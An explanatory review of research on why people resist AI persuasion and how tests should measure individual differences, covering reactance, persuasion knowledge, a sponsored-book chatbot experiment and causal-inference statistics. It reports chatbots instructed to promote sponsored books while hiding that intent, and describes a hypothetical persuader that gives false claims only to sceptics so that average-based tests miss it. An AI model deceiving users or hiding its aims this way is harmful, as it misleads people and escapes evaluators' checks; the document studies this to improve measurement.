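# Individual differences in resistance to AI persuasion, and how tests should measure them

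## Resistance to persuasion and what an average score leaves out

AI persuasion is the use of AI-generated text or speech to change what people think or do. Most recent research on it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a typical experiment, people discuss a political or factual question with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some researchers run these experiments because they worry that campaigns could use chatbots to swing voters. Others hope that chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories. Both groups usually report one main result, the average shift in opinion after a conversation.

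People differ a great deal in how they respond to persuasion. Some barely change their views, and some may move away from the position being argued. A chatbot that persuades people who disagreed can have the same average score as one that strengthens the views of people who already half agreed.

### How the standard test works

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a version of the test with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Those in the treatment group then chatted for two to ten turns with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had instructed to persuade them of a specified stance. Afterwards the participant rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The average effect is the treatment group's mean final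 rating minus the control group's, and it came to 9.4 points across the conditions tested. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likens a shift of about 10 points to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it.

The control group shows how much ratings change without persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they believed and had an AI argue against it. Belief fell by 14.6 points. It also fell by 1.4 points among people who chatted with the AI about something unrelated, such as cats versus dogs, so the argument itself accounts for about 13 points.

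"Control" has a different meaning in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026). *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested the effect of labelling a chatbot, and its control group talked to the same persuasive chatbot without a label. The 12.6-point shift reported for that group is therefore a simple before-and-after change and is not comparable with the 9.4 points above. Even comparable experiments give no single figure for how persuasive AI is. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results varied substantially between studies, perhaps because of differences in the topic and in how interactive the exchange was.

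In what follows, the *persuader* is the AI system or human doing the arguing and the *recipient* is the person on the other end. A *group effect* is the average effect among recipients who share some trait that the researchers measured beforehand (statisticians say "conditional average treatment effect"). If the groups cover everybody, the overall average is just the group effects weighted by size:

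average effect = (share of group 1 × effect in group 1) + (share of group 2 × effect in group 2) + …

Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 15.2 points among recipients who initially disagreed with the persuader's stance, compared with 9.4 points among all recipients. The people one might expect to resist most were therefore persuaded more than the rest. Part of the reason may be that they had more room to move on the scale, since someone who starts at 20 can rise by 80 points and someone who starts at 95 can rise by only five. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that one knows who the resistant people are.

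### Who counts as resistant

*Resistance* here means a recipient's tendency to move little, or to move the other way, when someone tries to persuade them. Psychologists also use the word for a motive. The literature review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) distinguishes "outcome resistance", a lack of attitude change, from "motivated resistance", a state in which the person tries to keep their current attitude. Neither guarantees the other. A recipient's attitude can stay the same because the argument was dull or because they already rated their agreement at 97, while someone who contests every point can still end up six points closer to the persuader. The two ratings in a standard test concern only the outcome, and they are an unreliable guide even to that for any one person, since nobody can see how the same person would have answered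 without the conversation.

At least four sorts of people go by the name "resistant".

*Initial opponents* disagreed with the persuader's position before the conversation. Whether someone is an opponent depends on both the person and the topic, and an experimenter can control it by choosing which side the persuader argues. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), a chatbot tried to raise the scores of participants who started below 40 and lower the scores of those who started above 60. Every participant outside the middle of the scale was therefore an opponent, but would have been a supporter if the chatbot had argued the other side.

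Reactance is the motive to restore a freedom that one feels is under threat, and it appears as anger and counterarguing. People high in *trait reactance* feel it readily in many situations and resent pressure itself. Researchers usually measure the trait with a questionnaire, the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial of a health video, used an 11-item version that includes "I resist the attempts of others to influence me" and "I find contradicting others stimulating". Those items would identify the same people whether the persuader was a chatbot or a person.

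People who *distrust AI* object to the source. Costello and colleagues measured this by asking participants to rate the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 1 to 7. A general question like this can miss that a person who is wary of AI may still like the assistant they use. The field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) asked separately about trust in its own assistant and trust in AI generally. Participants' opinion of the assistant was already improving before the persuasion started, including relative to AI in general.

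Finally, some people are *alert to persuasion tactics*. They have a lot of what researchers call persuasion knowledge, the beliefs about persuaders' motives and methods that people use to cope with persuasion. An advertising executive who uses chatbots all day may trust the technology, agree with the conclusion, feel no irritation, and still notice that the chatbot listed the benefits and left out the drawbacks.

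There is some experimental evidence that people can become more resistant to AI persuasion without a detectable drop in trust in AI or rise in anger. Orchinik and Rand showed some participants a short warning that language models can be set up to persuade and may present facts selectively. The warning cut opinion change by about 48%. General trust in AI fell by only 0.83 points out of 100, which is within the range of chance, so people apparently became more guarded about the conversation but not about AI in general. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the chatbot's actual instructions, which cut opinion change by a similar amount, from about 13 points to 6.3. Those people scored higher on persuasion knowledge and counterargued more, but they were not detectably angrier, and anger is one of the two components of reactance. Opponents of the policy were angrier and counterargued more overall,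 but the researchers found no evidence that the effect of the disclosure depended on people's initial views. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a training exercise of about 15 minutes made people less susceptible to AI persuasion, and neither trust in AI nor self-rated AI literacy accounted for the change.

These experiments, however, put people on their guard for only a few minutes. People who are habitually on guard may be different, and in ordinary life the four kinds surely overlap. The treatments in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) made participants rate the chatbot as less persuasive and also lowered their general trust in AI chatbots by a tenth of a standard deviation. This suggests that suspicion in one conversation can spread to AI chatbots in general.

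People in these groups can still be persuaded. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that each extra step of trust in AI went with about 2.1 points more persuasion, but people one standard deviation below the average in trust still moved by 10.7 points. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions, found that participants whose own rankings lay further from the AI's moved further towards it, even though they were more inclined to judge its advice wrong. Participants who rated themselves as more expert had more moral trust in the AI but moved less. The paper concludes that "skepticism and behavioral resistance are not equivalent". Traits such as distrust are better used to predict who will move little, and a test then has to check that prediction.

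### Persuaders with equal averages

Suppose four chatbots all score 8 on the standard test, and a fifth of the recipients (the sceptics) distrust AI.

| Invented persuader | Effect on the other 80% | Effect on the sceptical 20% | Average effect | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8 | +8 | 8 | Same for everyone |
| B | +10 | 0 | 8 | Same for everyone |
| C | +12 | −8 | 8 | Same for everyone |
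| D | +8 | +8 | 8 | False claims, to sceptics only |

For C the sum is 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 8, or 8. If C talked to a million people, it would leave 200,000 of them further from its position than they would otherwise have been, a result known as backlash. Suppose its developer then makes C more forceful, and the effects become +15 and −15. The average rises to 9, so someone who looked only at the average would see a small improvement, even though the backlash had nearly doubled.

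Reporting group effects exposes B and C only if the researchers pick the right groups. If they divide the recipients by sex, and men and women are equally likely to be sceptics, both groups will show an effect of 8 and all four chatbots will look alike. Dividing by starting opinion could fail in the same way, because many people who distrust AI will already agree with the position it argues for. This is the practical reason for distinguishing the four kinds of resistance.

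D has an effect of 8 in every group, however the sample is divided, so it can be caught only by reading what it wrote and to whom. More generally, a model's effect is a poor measure of its conduct. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately in nine studies with 10,101 participants. How often a Google model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far people's beliefs and behaviour changed. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), a smaller experiment with spoken conversations about feminism, coded the model's rhetorical techniques and found differences that the overall opinion shifts would not have revealed. However, those differences were between the two sides the model argued, not between kinds of recipient.

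Fact-checking helps less if the checkers pool the results, because a high overall accuracy can hide false claims made to one group. Suppose that sceptics are a fifth of D's audience, that half of what D tells them is false, and that everything it tells other people is true. If D makes equally many claims to each person, 90% of its claims are accurate overall. Hackenburg and colleagues rated only 81% of their real models' claims as accurate.

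### How a persuader can respond to differences

A chatbot can behave like D only if something in its input or training distinguishes sceptics from other people. Persuaders deal with such differences in four main ways, and one system can combine several.

The simplest persuader ignores individual differences and gives everyone the same text. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues had people read a fixed 200-word message, which for GPT-4o moved opinion by about 6 points. Even a fixed message can affect people very differently. A blunt leaflet may please most readers and anger the rest, which is enough to produce B or C. Unequal group effects therefore don't prove that a system adapts to people, and D shows that a system can adapt and still affect groups equally.

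A second kind *receives a profile*. In one condition of the same research, the model's instructions included the recipient's first rating and their explanation of it. Across the three methods of personalisation that the team tried, the average gain was 0.43 points. This is small compared with the effect without personalisation, which Hackenburg and colleagues put at 8.5 points in the journal version of the paper. The gain is also an average, so it may hide differences between recipients.

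A third kind *infers traits during the conversation*. For example, a recipient may type that they don't trust chatbots, which gives the model relevant information without anyone supplying a profile. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) describes a framework, from research by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, that separates how AI gathers personal information from how it then personalises messages. Adapting mid-conversation can affect resistance directly. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), people who talked with a model that adjusted its stance during the conversation reported less reactance than people whose model kept to one position (2.09 against 2.75). The label "no personalisation" can therefore mislead when applied to a live chat. It normally means that the researchers supplied no profile, but the model may have inferred one from the replies.

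In the fourth kind, the differences come from *training on people's responses*. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a recipient's belief would change given the conversation so far. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For openly available models, this raised the average by 2.3 points. Because the prediction depends on what the recipient has already written, such a system can end up answering hostile and friendly recipients differently, even if nobody defined "hostile" or asked for this. The same procedure also raised the proportion of inaccurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. That figure combines all recipients, so we can't tell from it whether people who argued back received more of the inaccurate claims than people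 who agreed.

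## Why people resist, according to psychology

Psychologists have several explanations of why people resist persuasion, and each implies different advice for a persuader. Fransen and colleagues distinguish three motives: people feel that someone is threatening their freedom, they are reluctant to change, or they worry about deception. A person can have one of these motives without the others. For example, someone who hates being told what to do may ignore a chatbot's advice despite trusting its facts completely, while someone who suspects the chatbot of working for an advertiser may not mind being given advice. A persuader that could tell which motive each person had would have a reason to talk to them differently.

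### Reactance

The best-known theory about freedom comes from the psychologist Jack Brehm's *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966). According to the theory, when something threatens or removes a freedom people believe they have, they feel an unpleasant state called reactance and try to restore the freedom.

Suppose a chatbot tells someone that they must stop eating meat. They thought this was their own decision, so they feel pushed and get irritated. They may order a burger, which Brehm would call direct restoration. They may also decide that the chatbot is stupid, or find steak more appealing than before. *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, 2015) describes all of these responses. It also explains that reactance grows with the importance of the freedom and the perceived size of the threat, so the same command should irritate a keen meat-eater more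 than someone who rarely eats meat.

People who already agree with a message can also show reactance. The freedoms that Fransen and colleagues list include the freedom to avoid committing to any position, so someone who mildly agrees with a chatbot can still resent being pressed to say so.

Brehm thought researchers couldn't measure reactance directly. James Dillard and Lijiang Shen (2005) found a way in *On the Nature of Reactance and Its Role in Persuasive Health Communication*. They first asked whether people felt threatened, with items such as "The message tried to pressure me". They then asked how irritated, angry, annoyed and aggravated people felt, and had them write down whatever came to mind. Independent raters coded these thoughts as supportive, neutral or negative.

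Dillard and Shen compared four statistical models of what happens between the threat and the response. In one, only thoughts mattered, and in another, only anger. A third gave anger and thoughts separate effects, and a fourth treated them as parts of a single state. The fourth fitted best in both of their studies, and Steindl and colleagues report that a later meta-analysis of 20 studies agreed. The usual picture is therefore:

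forceful message → perceived threat → reactance (anger and negative thoughts) → less persuasion

Many researchers now use a shorter questionnaire. In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, participants rated whether their thoughts had been mostly unfavourable, negative or bad, and the researchers averaged these answers with the anger ratings. This takes less work than coding written thoughts, but it doesn't record what the objections were. The average can also give the same score to a furious person with no objections and a calm person with many.

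People who object without getting angry matter for AI persuasion. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, disclosure increased counterarguing but did not detectably increase anger, which fits badly with a model in which the two rise and fall together. *The Psychological Reactance Process Model*, a newer account from LMU Munich, separates the emotional process from the cognitive one because the older model left it unclear how they interact. Whichever model is right, reporting anger and counterarguing separately has little downside, because the two measures can still be combined afterwards.

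All of this concerns a person's reaction to one message. Researchers mostly measure trait reactance with the Hong scale, but they disagree about what its items, such as "Advice and recommendations usually induce me to do just the opposite", measure. Steindl and colleagues describe one team that cut the original 18 items to ten measuring a single trait, and another that found two traits, one emotional and one cognitive. *The factorial structure of the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale* compared 12 proposed structures in Finnish samples of 624 and 518 people. The results favoured a single trait, but in the exploratory analyses it accounted for only about 40% of the variation in answers.

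The scale's four subscales are less reliable than the scale as a whole. Reliability is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than noise, and the conventional minimum is 0.70. The whole scale's reliability was about 0.8 in two Australian studies. *Reactance, Decisional Procrastination, and Hesitation*, a study of clutter, cites reliabilities between 0.48 and 0.63 for the subscales in an American sample. The lowest figure is for the subscale on advice and recommendations, which is a problem because chatbots mostly give advice.

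Low reliability makes a trait look less important than it is. If the outcome is measured without error, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Suppose the true correlation between reactance and resistance to a chatbot is 0.30. Researchers would expect to observe a correlation of about 0.21 with the advice subscale and about 0.27 with the whole scale. A small study that used the subscale could easily fail to detect the correlation and conclude that reactance doesn't matter with AI.

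Even a good measure of who is reactant may not help a persuader decide how to talk to them. In *When Visual Communication Backfires*, Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues (2025) showed environmental adverts to 240 people in one experiment and 259 in another. Some adverts used pushier images, such as an angry face, a person photographed from below, or a crossed-out picture of cars beside a ticked picture of a train. These images made people feel more threatened and persuaded them less. Political conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by every advert, but the pushier images did not have a larger effect on them. An advertiser would therefore have done better to show the gentler images to everyone than to save them for conservatives.

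### Persuasion knowledge

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Marian Friestad and Peter Wright, 1994) starts from the observation that people face attempts to persuade them throughout their lives and learn from them. A shopper knows something about the product, the seller, and selling itself. This last kind of knowledge is called persuasion knowledge, and it includes beliefs about how well particular tactics work.

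The model's central event is a "change of meaning", in which a person realises that something they thought was innocent is a tactic. For example, a user might be pleased when a chatbot compliments their taste, but then notice that each compliment comes just before a product suggestion. From then on, they see the compliments as a sales tactic, and perhaps see the rest of the conversation differently too.

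Friestad and Wright thought that people use their knowledge of persuasion to pursue their own goals, so it does not always make them resist. One goal may be to get good advice from a biased adviser. Someone can also know why a charity put one child's photograph on its leaflet and donate anyway.

Persuasion knowledge reduces persuasion only when it comes to mind, which takes attention. In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani (2000) studied reactions to a shop assistant who flattered a customer. When the ulterior motive was not obvious, people who were busy with the customer's role were less suspicious than people who only watched. A chatbot user trying to choose a mortgage is busy in the same way as the customer.

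Martin Eisend and colleagues (2020) found in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* that telling people about the motive also increased their persuasion knowledge and resistance on average, and lowered their opinion of the brand and of the source's credibility. But Mathew Isaac and Kent Grayson (2017) showed in *Beyond Skepticism* that persuasion knowledge can increase credibility when people consider the tactic trustworthy. This suggests that alert recipients are likely to resist selectively. A chatbot that makes an honest case with good sources may persuade them as much as it persuades anyone else.

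People's knowledge of persuasion tactics may also be out of date. They have had decades to learn how salespeople and advertisers persuade, but only a few years to learn how chatbots do. Someone watching for flattery and false urgency may miss other tactics that a language model uses.

### Inoculation

The social psychologist William McGuire proposed in the early 1960s that people could become resistant to arguments much as they do to viruses, through exposure to a weakened form. He worked with beliefs that almost nobody had heard questioned, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. In a typical inoculation, people learn that their belief may come under attack, read a weak version of the attack and see it refuted. This helps them resist a stronger attack later. John Banas and Stephen Rains (2010) confirmed in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* that inoculation protected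 people better than no treatment, and better than giving them more arguments for what they already believed.

This kind of resistance can be confined to a single topic. A trade union official who has heard every argument against strikes is well inoculated against them, but may have no answer to arguments about nuclear power. Neither a personality questionnaire nor a question about trust in AI would detect this. Researchers could instead ask people beforehand which arguments on the topic they already know and how they would answer them.

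### Improving the offer or lowering the resistance

Eric Knowles and Jay Linn, who edited *Resistance and Persuasion* (2004), divided persuasion strategies into two kinds. "Alpha" strategies make the offer more attractive, for instance with better reasons, a discount or an expert's endorsement. "Omega" strategies reduce resistance to the offer without changing it, for instance by giving a money-back guarantee or admitting that the listener has good reason to be doubtful.

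Barbara Davis and Knowles (1999) tested an odder omega strategy by having people sell charity cards door to door. The sellers did better when they gave the price as 300 pennies, then added that this was three dollars and a bargain. Davis and Knowles proposed that the strange price briefly disrupted customers' resistance, making them more open to the claim that the cards were a bargain.

In its simplest form the idea is that

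effect = attraction of the offer − resistance to it

The distinction matters because the two kinds of strategy can affect different people. Persuader B from the earlier table had an effect of +10 on most recipients and 0 on the sceptical fifth, for an average of 8. Suppose attraction contributes 10 points for everyone, and sceptics have 10 points of resistance while the others have none. An alpha strategy that adds one point of attraction raises the effect to 11 for most people and 1 for sceptics. An omega strategy that halves resistance leaves most people at 10 and raises sceptics to 5. Both strategies raise the average to 9, but the omega strategy's entire gain comes from the sceptics.

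A single strategy can change both terms of this subtraction. Telling people that an offer ends tonight may make it both more attractive and more annoying. If the annoyance is concentrated among sceptics, selling more forcefully produces something like persuader C, whose average rose while its backlash got worse.

### What an adaptive persuader would do with a sceptic

These psychologists' theories imply something about how a language model would treat sceptics if it adapted to them successfully, though none of the psychologists had language models in mind.

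| Why the person resists | What the persuader would change | What a test would observe if this worked |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes pressure | Suggest instead of command, and mention that the person can refuse | Fewer commands to reactant people, less anger, and a larger effect on them |
| Suspects the motive | Hide the aim, or use only tactics that the person would consider fair | Few people notice a hidden aim, and some change their minds back on learning of it |
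| Has rehearsed the counterarguments | Drop the familiar arguments and find new ones | Less familiar arguments to well-prepared people, and fewer ready answers from them |
| Has doubts about the offer | Acknowledge the doubts and answer them | More concessions and reassurance to doubtful people, and a larger effect on them |

A polite chatbot may be polite to everybody, so politeness alone doesn't show that it adapts to the person. Researchers have to find that it softens its language more for sceptics than for other people. To show that adapting helps, they also have to find that softening works better on sceptics than on others. Bünzli and colleagues looked for this kind of difference in conservatives and didn't find it.

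When people resist because they are suspicious, an honest chatbot might win them over by showing its sources, and a dishonest one by pretending to have no view. Asking people afterwards what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would help to distinguish the two.

### Softer chatbots

The advice to avoid commands seems to hold for chatbots. In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), 158 people imagined that they were about to do something inadvisable, such as eat a burger or water the garden with a hosepipe. A chatbot then corrected them in one of three styles. The direct chatbot told them what not to do and what to do instead. The polite one asked whether they had considered an alternative. The third used "verbal leakage", in which it let slip its disapproval, hesitated and then corrected itself.

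The direct style produced more reactance and weaker intentions to follow the advice. The polite style made people least angry and was generally the most persuasive, but participants found it boring. Verbal leakage was more persuasive than the direct style but less persuasive than the polite one. It provoked some reactance, but people found it surprising and funny.

The study is better evidence about irritation than about behaviour, because participants acted out intentions the researchers had given them and did not have to give up a real burger. The direct chatbot was also blunter than most commercial ones. The finding about boredom is still useful, because a chatbot polite enough to avoid reactance in a five-minute experiment might lose the same person's attention over a month.

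Politeness may not be the best way to make a request less threatening to someone's freedom. Cox and colleagues cite earlier research in which a direct request followed by a reminder that the person was free to refuse seemed less threatening than a polite request, and got more compliance. It is also unclear whether a chatbot should seem more human. In one study they review, about dietary advice, commands provoked more reactance as text than when a robot with non-verbal cues gave them. In another, about sustainability, more humanlike social cues increased reactance, particularly alongside controlling language.

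### Why people argue less with an AI

Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, reports that people argue less with a machine than with a person. Under reactance theory, one might expect the opposite, since taking orders from a machine can feel insulting. In experiments by Tomaino and Jung, participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others to an AI. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's initial position.

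People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. They explicitly disagreed less, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino thinks this matters because arguing makes people come up with reasons for what they already believe, which strengthens the belief.

The proposed explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little chance of changing an AI's. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people, and many thought that it had no real opinions or that its position was hard-coded. Participants argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank, when researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded or when they had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. The AI also lost its advantage when it sent a one-way message. All three results are hard to explain by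 credibility alone, because a source that people find more credible should keep its advantage in a one-way message.

Similarly, in older experiments on reactance described by Steindl and colleagues, people rationalised a restriction that was certain to take effect but reacted against one that might still be prevented. In both cases, people seem to resist only when resistance could achieve something.

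However, *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025, *PNAS Nexus*) found that conversations with an AI changed beliefs whether people perceived their partner as a machine or a person. The topics may explain the difference. People may care little about when to exercise, so they might argue about it only if they think they could win. Someone who believes that the moon landings were staged may defend the belief, or be waiting for evidence, no matter who they are talking to. This is a guess, and checking it would take an experiment that varied both the topic and whether the partner was labelled as an AI or a person.

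Tomaino's results complicate the advice to acknowledge a sceptic's doubts. Conceding a point shows respect for the person's judgement, which should reduce reactance. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, people reported less reactance to a model that adjusted its stance. But a concession also shows that the chatbot might change its position, which on Tomaino's account should encourage people to argue, making them harder to persuade. Concessions would therefore look like a good strategy in a test that measured only anger, but might look like a bad one if the test counted objections.

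If Tomaino is right, people's beliefs about AI also affect how much they resist it. Many users have probably noticed by now that a chatbot may change its answer if they object. These users would argue more than people who think chatbots are hard-coded, whether or not they trust chatbots. A test could measure this belief by asking people beforehand whether they think the AI can change its answer.

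Someone who stops arguing with a chatbot may be listening, or may have decided that it isn't worth answering. In Tomaino's experiments, quieter people were persuaded more on average, but someone who deeply distrusts AI could be quiet for the second reason. Researchers therefore can't identify resistant people just by counting the objections in a transcript.

### Shopping with a chatbot that has a motive

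In the most informative experiment on hidden motives, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. They marked as sponsored a random fifth of the books each person saw. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five language models that were among the strongest at the start of 2026.

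| Condition | What shoppers knew | What the system did | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | Nothing | Listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | Nothing | Showed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | Nothing | Promoted sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, open persuasion | A warning, and "Sponsored" labels | Promoted sponsored books | 55.5% | 35.1% |
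| Chat, concealed persuasion | Nothing | Promoted sponsored books and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. If people had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Moving from search to chat made little difference by itself, but telling the chatbot to persuade made a large difference.

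Most people lacked suspicion more than skill, so they never got to use their persuasion knowledge. Only 22.3% reported any bias in the ordinary persuasion condition, and 14.6% did with concealment. Those who noticed bias were fairly good at identifying sponsored books. On average, 80.1% of the books they named in the ordinary condition were sponsored, compared with 68.0% with concealment.

The chatbots' tactics may explain why. Nearly all the chatbots praised the sponsored books, but praise did not predict which conversations ended in a sponsored choice, possibly because it was so common. The strongest predictor was adding caveats to the other books, followed by describing those books in a flat, perfunctory way. A shopper who has learned to be wary of enthusiastic sales talk won't be alarmed by a dull description of another book. These are correlations, as Salvi and colleagues acknowledge,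 because the models chose their own tactics, possibly in response to the shopper.

When the chatbot hid its intent, it was harder to detect, but persuasion fell by 20.5 percentage points. The concealing models wrote less one-sided descriptions. The gap in length between their descriptions of sponsored and other books fell from 67 words to 29, and they relied less on linking sponsored books to the shopper's tastes. Differences like these statistically accounted for over 90% of the drop in persuasion.

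So concealment can make a persuader less effective, and an adaptive persuader would do best to use it only where necessary. In an invented example, open enthusiasm wins over 70% of trusting shoppers and 25% of suspicious ones, while a subtle approach wins over 40% of both. The most effective policy would be to show enthusiasm to the trusting shoppers and be subtle with the suspicious ones. Salvi and colleagues didn't test such a policy, since they gave every chatbot in a condition the same instructions. But the example shows how hiding from sceptics alone could increase persuasion even though hiding from everyone does not.

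After the task, participants could keep their book or take a dollar. The researchers then told them which books had been sponsored and let them choose again. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 points in the chat with placement only, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in search. Salvi and colleagues interpret the fall as reactance to manipulation. It may be, but a calm person would also value a recommendation less after learning that it was an advertisement. Researchers can't separate these explanations using only the choice between a book and a dollar, but they could by adding the anger and threat questions from Dillard and Shen's research.

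### Whether disclosure protects people or annoys them

The theories disagree most clearly about what happens when a chatbot has to disclose that it is trying to persuade. According to the persuasion knowledge model, the disclosure helps people judge the message. Reactance theory suggests that people may just take it as a sign that someone is trying to control them, which would make them angry and less willing to listen to arguments, good or bad. In both cases the average persuasive effect should fall, so a lower average doesn't show that the disclosure helped anyone judge the message.

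In the shopping experiment, the warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues had planned their sample to detect differences of about ten points, so they could have missed a modest benefit, but a large one is unlikely. They also ran the condition with the warning and labels in February and the ordinary persuasion condition in January, which makes the comparison a little weaker than one within a single wave of recruits. People who had seen the warning and labels changed their minds after the debriefing as often as people who had seen neither, which suggests that they had not fully understood what the labels meant.

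By contrast, Orchinik and Rand's warning and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure each roughly halved opinion change. The difference may be due to what people learned from each. Shoppers who see a "Sponsored" label learn that someone has paid to promote a book, but not that the chatbot will find fault with the alternatives. The warning and the disclosure described how a chatbot might argue, for example by selecting its facts. In Friestad and Wright's terms, the label gave people knowledge about the seller, and the other two gave them knowledge about sales tactics. The comparison is rough, because the label experiment measured which book people chose and the other two measured political opinions. People may also care less about being steered towards a novel than towards a policy.

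Annoyance seems a weaker explanation, at least of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result, because they detected no rise in anger. Explanations can even reduce irritation. In *Don't touch that dial*, a study of smart thermostats, people felt more anger (1.77 against 1.49) and had more negative thoughts (2.83 against 2.44) when a setting changed without an explanation. However, revealing a chatbot's instructions is closer to a confession than to the kind of justification a thermostat gives.

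These results mostly describe people in general. Alert people may gain little from a disclosure because they had already guessed the motive, or they may gain the most because they know what to do with the information. Highly reactant people might merely be annoyed by it. To separate these possibilities, researchers could measure alertness and trait reactance beforehand, then randomly vary both the disclosure and the accuracy of the chatbot's claims. A disclosure that protects people should reduce their acceptance of false claims more than true ones, while one that only annoys them should reduce both equally.

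## What a randomised experiment can show about individuals

Researchers have to rely on traits they measured beforehand because no experiment can show how persuasion affected one particular person. Suppose Maria rates a policy at 40, talks to a chatbot and then rates it at 52. The effect on her isn't necessarily 12 points. It is the difference between 52 and the rating she would have given at that moment if she hadn't had the conversation:

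individual effect = rating with the conversation − rating without it

Without the conversation, Maria might have said 40 again, or she might have thought about the policy on her own and said 55. In the second case, the chatbot made her rating lower than it would have been. Nobody can observe her rating both with and without the conversation, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Testing her twice, once with the chatbot and once without, doesn't solve it, because the first test could affect her answers in the second.

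### From individuals to groups

Researchers can still estimate the average of everyone's individual effects. It equals the average rating with the conversation minus the average rating without it, and random assignment lets researchers estimate those two averages from different people. This also works within a group. If chance decides who talks to the chatbot, the distrustful people who talk to it should resemble, on average, the distrustful people who don't.

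Researchers have to measure the trait before the conversation. If they asked about trust in AI afterwards, a pushy chatbot might already have made some trusting people distrustful, and the distrustful people in the two halves of the experiment would no longer be comparable.

To find out whether two groups respond differently, researchers use an interaction test. They usually fit an equation such as

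rating = a + b × treated + c × distrustful + d × (treated × distrustful)

where "treated" and "distrustful" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The effect on trusting people is b, the effect on distrustful people is b + d, and the test asks whether d differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

Testing each group separately can wrongly suggest that a message persuaded only one of them. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) describes an experiment in which people read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. Among policy professionals, the article raised support on a seven-point scale by 0.52 points for Republicans (standard error 0.25) and 0.29 for Democrats (standard error 0.20). Only the Republican effect is statistically significant, but the two effects could easily be equal, because the difference between them is 0.23 points with a standard error of √(0.25²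 + 0.20²), or 0.32. In a second sample, recruited online, the effects were 1.13 for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. That difference is about 2.4 times its standard error, which is fairly good evidence that Republicans moved more.

### Searching through many traits

A researcher who doesn't know which trait matters may test twenty. If none matters and the tests are independent, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the twenty would need a p-value below 0.0025 instead of 0.05. Holm's method gives the same protection but is a little less strict after the first significant result. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings, rather than the chance of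 any. All three methods make real differences harder to detect.

In *The small effects of political advertising*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) routinely checked, in each of 29 weeks, whether some campaign adverts made people more likely to abandon the survey. Three tests were significant, when chance alone would produce one or two. None remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

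Separate tests can also miss a group that a combination of traits defines, such as distrustful people who know the topic well. A causal forest searches for such groups automatically. As Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, explain, the program builds many "trees", each from a random part of the data. A tree starts with everyone together and tries many ways of dividing them in two. It scores each division by

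(share in group 1) × (share in group 2) × (effect in group 1 − effect in group 2)²

Suppose dividing people by trust gives two equal groups with effects of 10 and 4. The score is 0.5 × 0.5 × (10 − 4)², or 9. Separating 5% of people with an effect of 16 from everyone else, with an effect of 6.5, scores 0.05 × 0.95 × (16 − 6.5)², or about 4.3, so the tree splits on trust. It then divides each half again in the same way. The forest predicts the effect for a new person by averaging the estimated effects of the final groups that person falls into, one from each tree.

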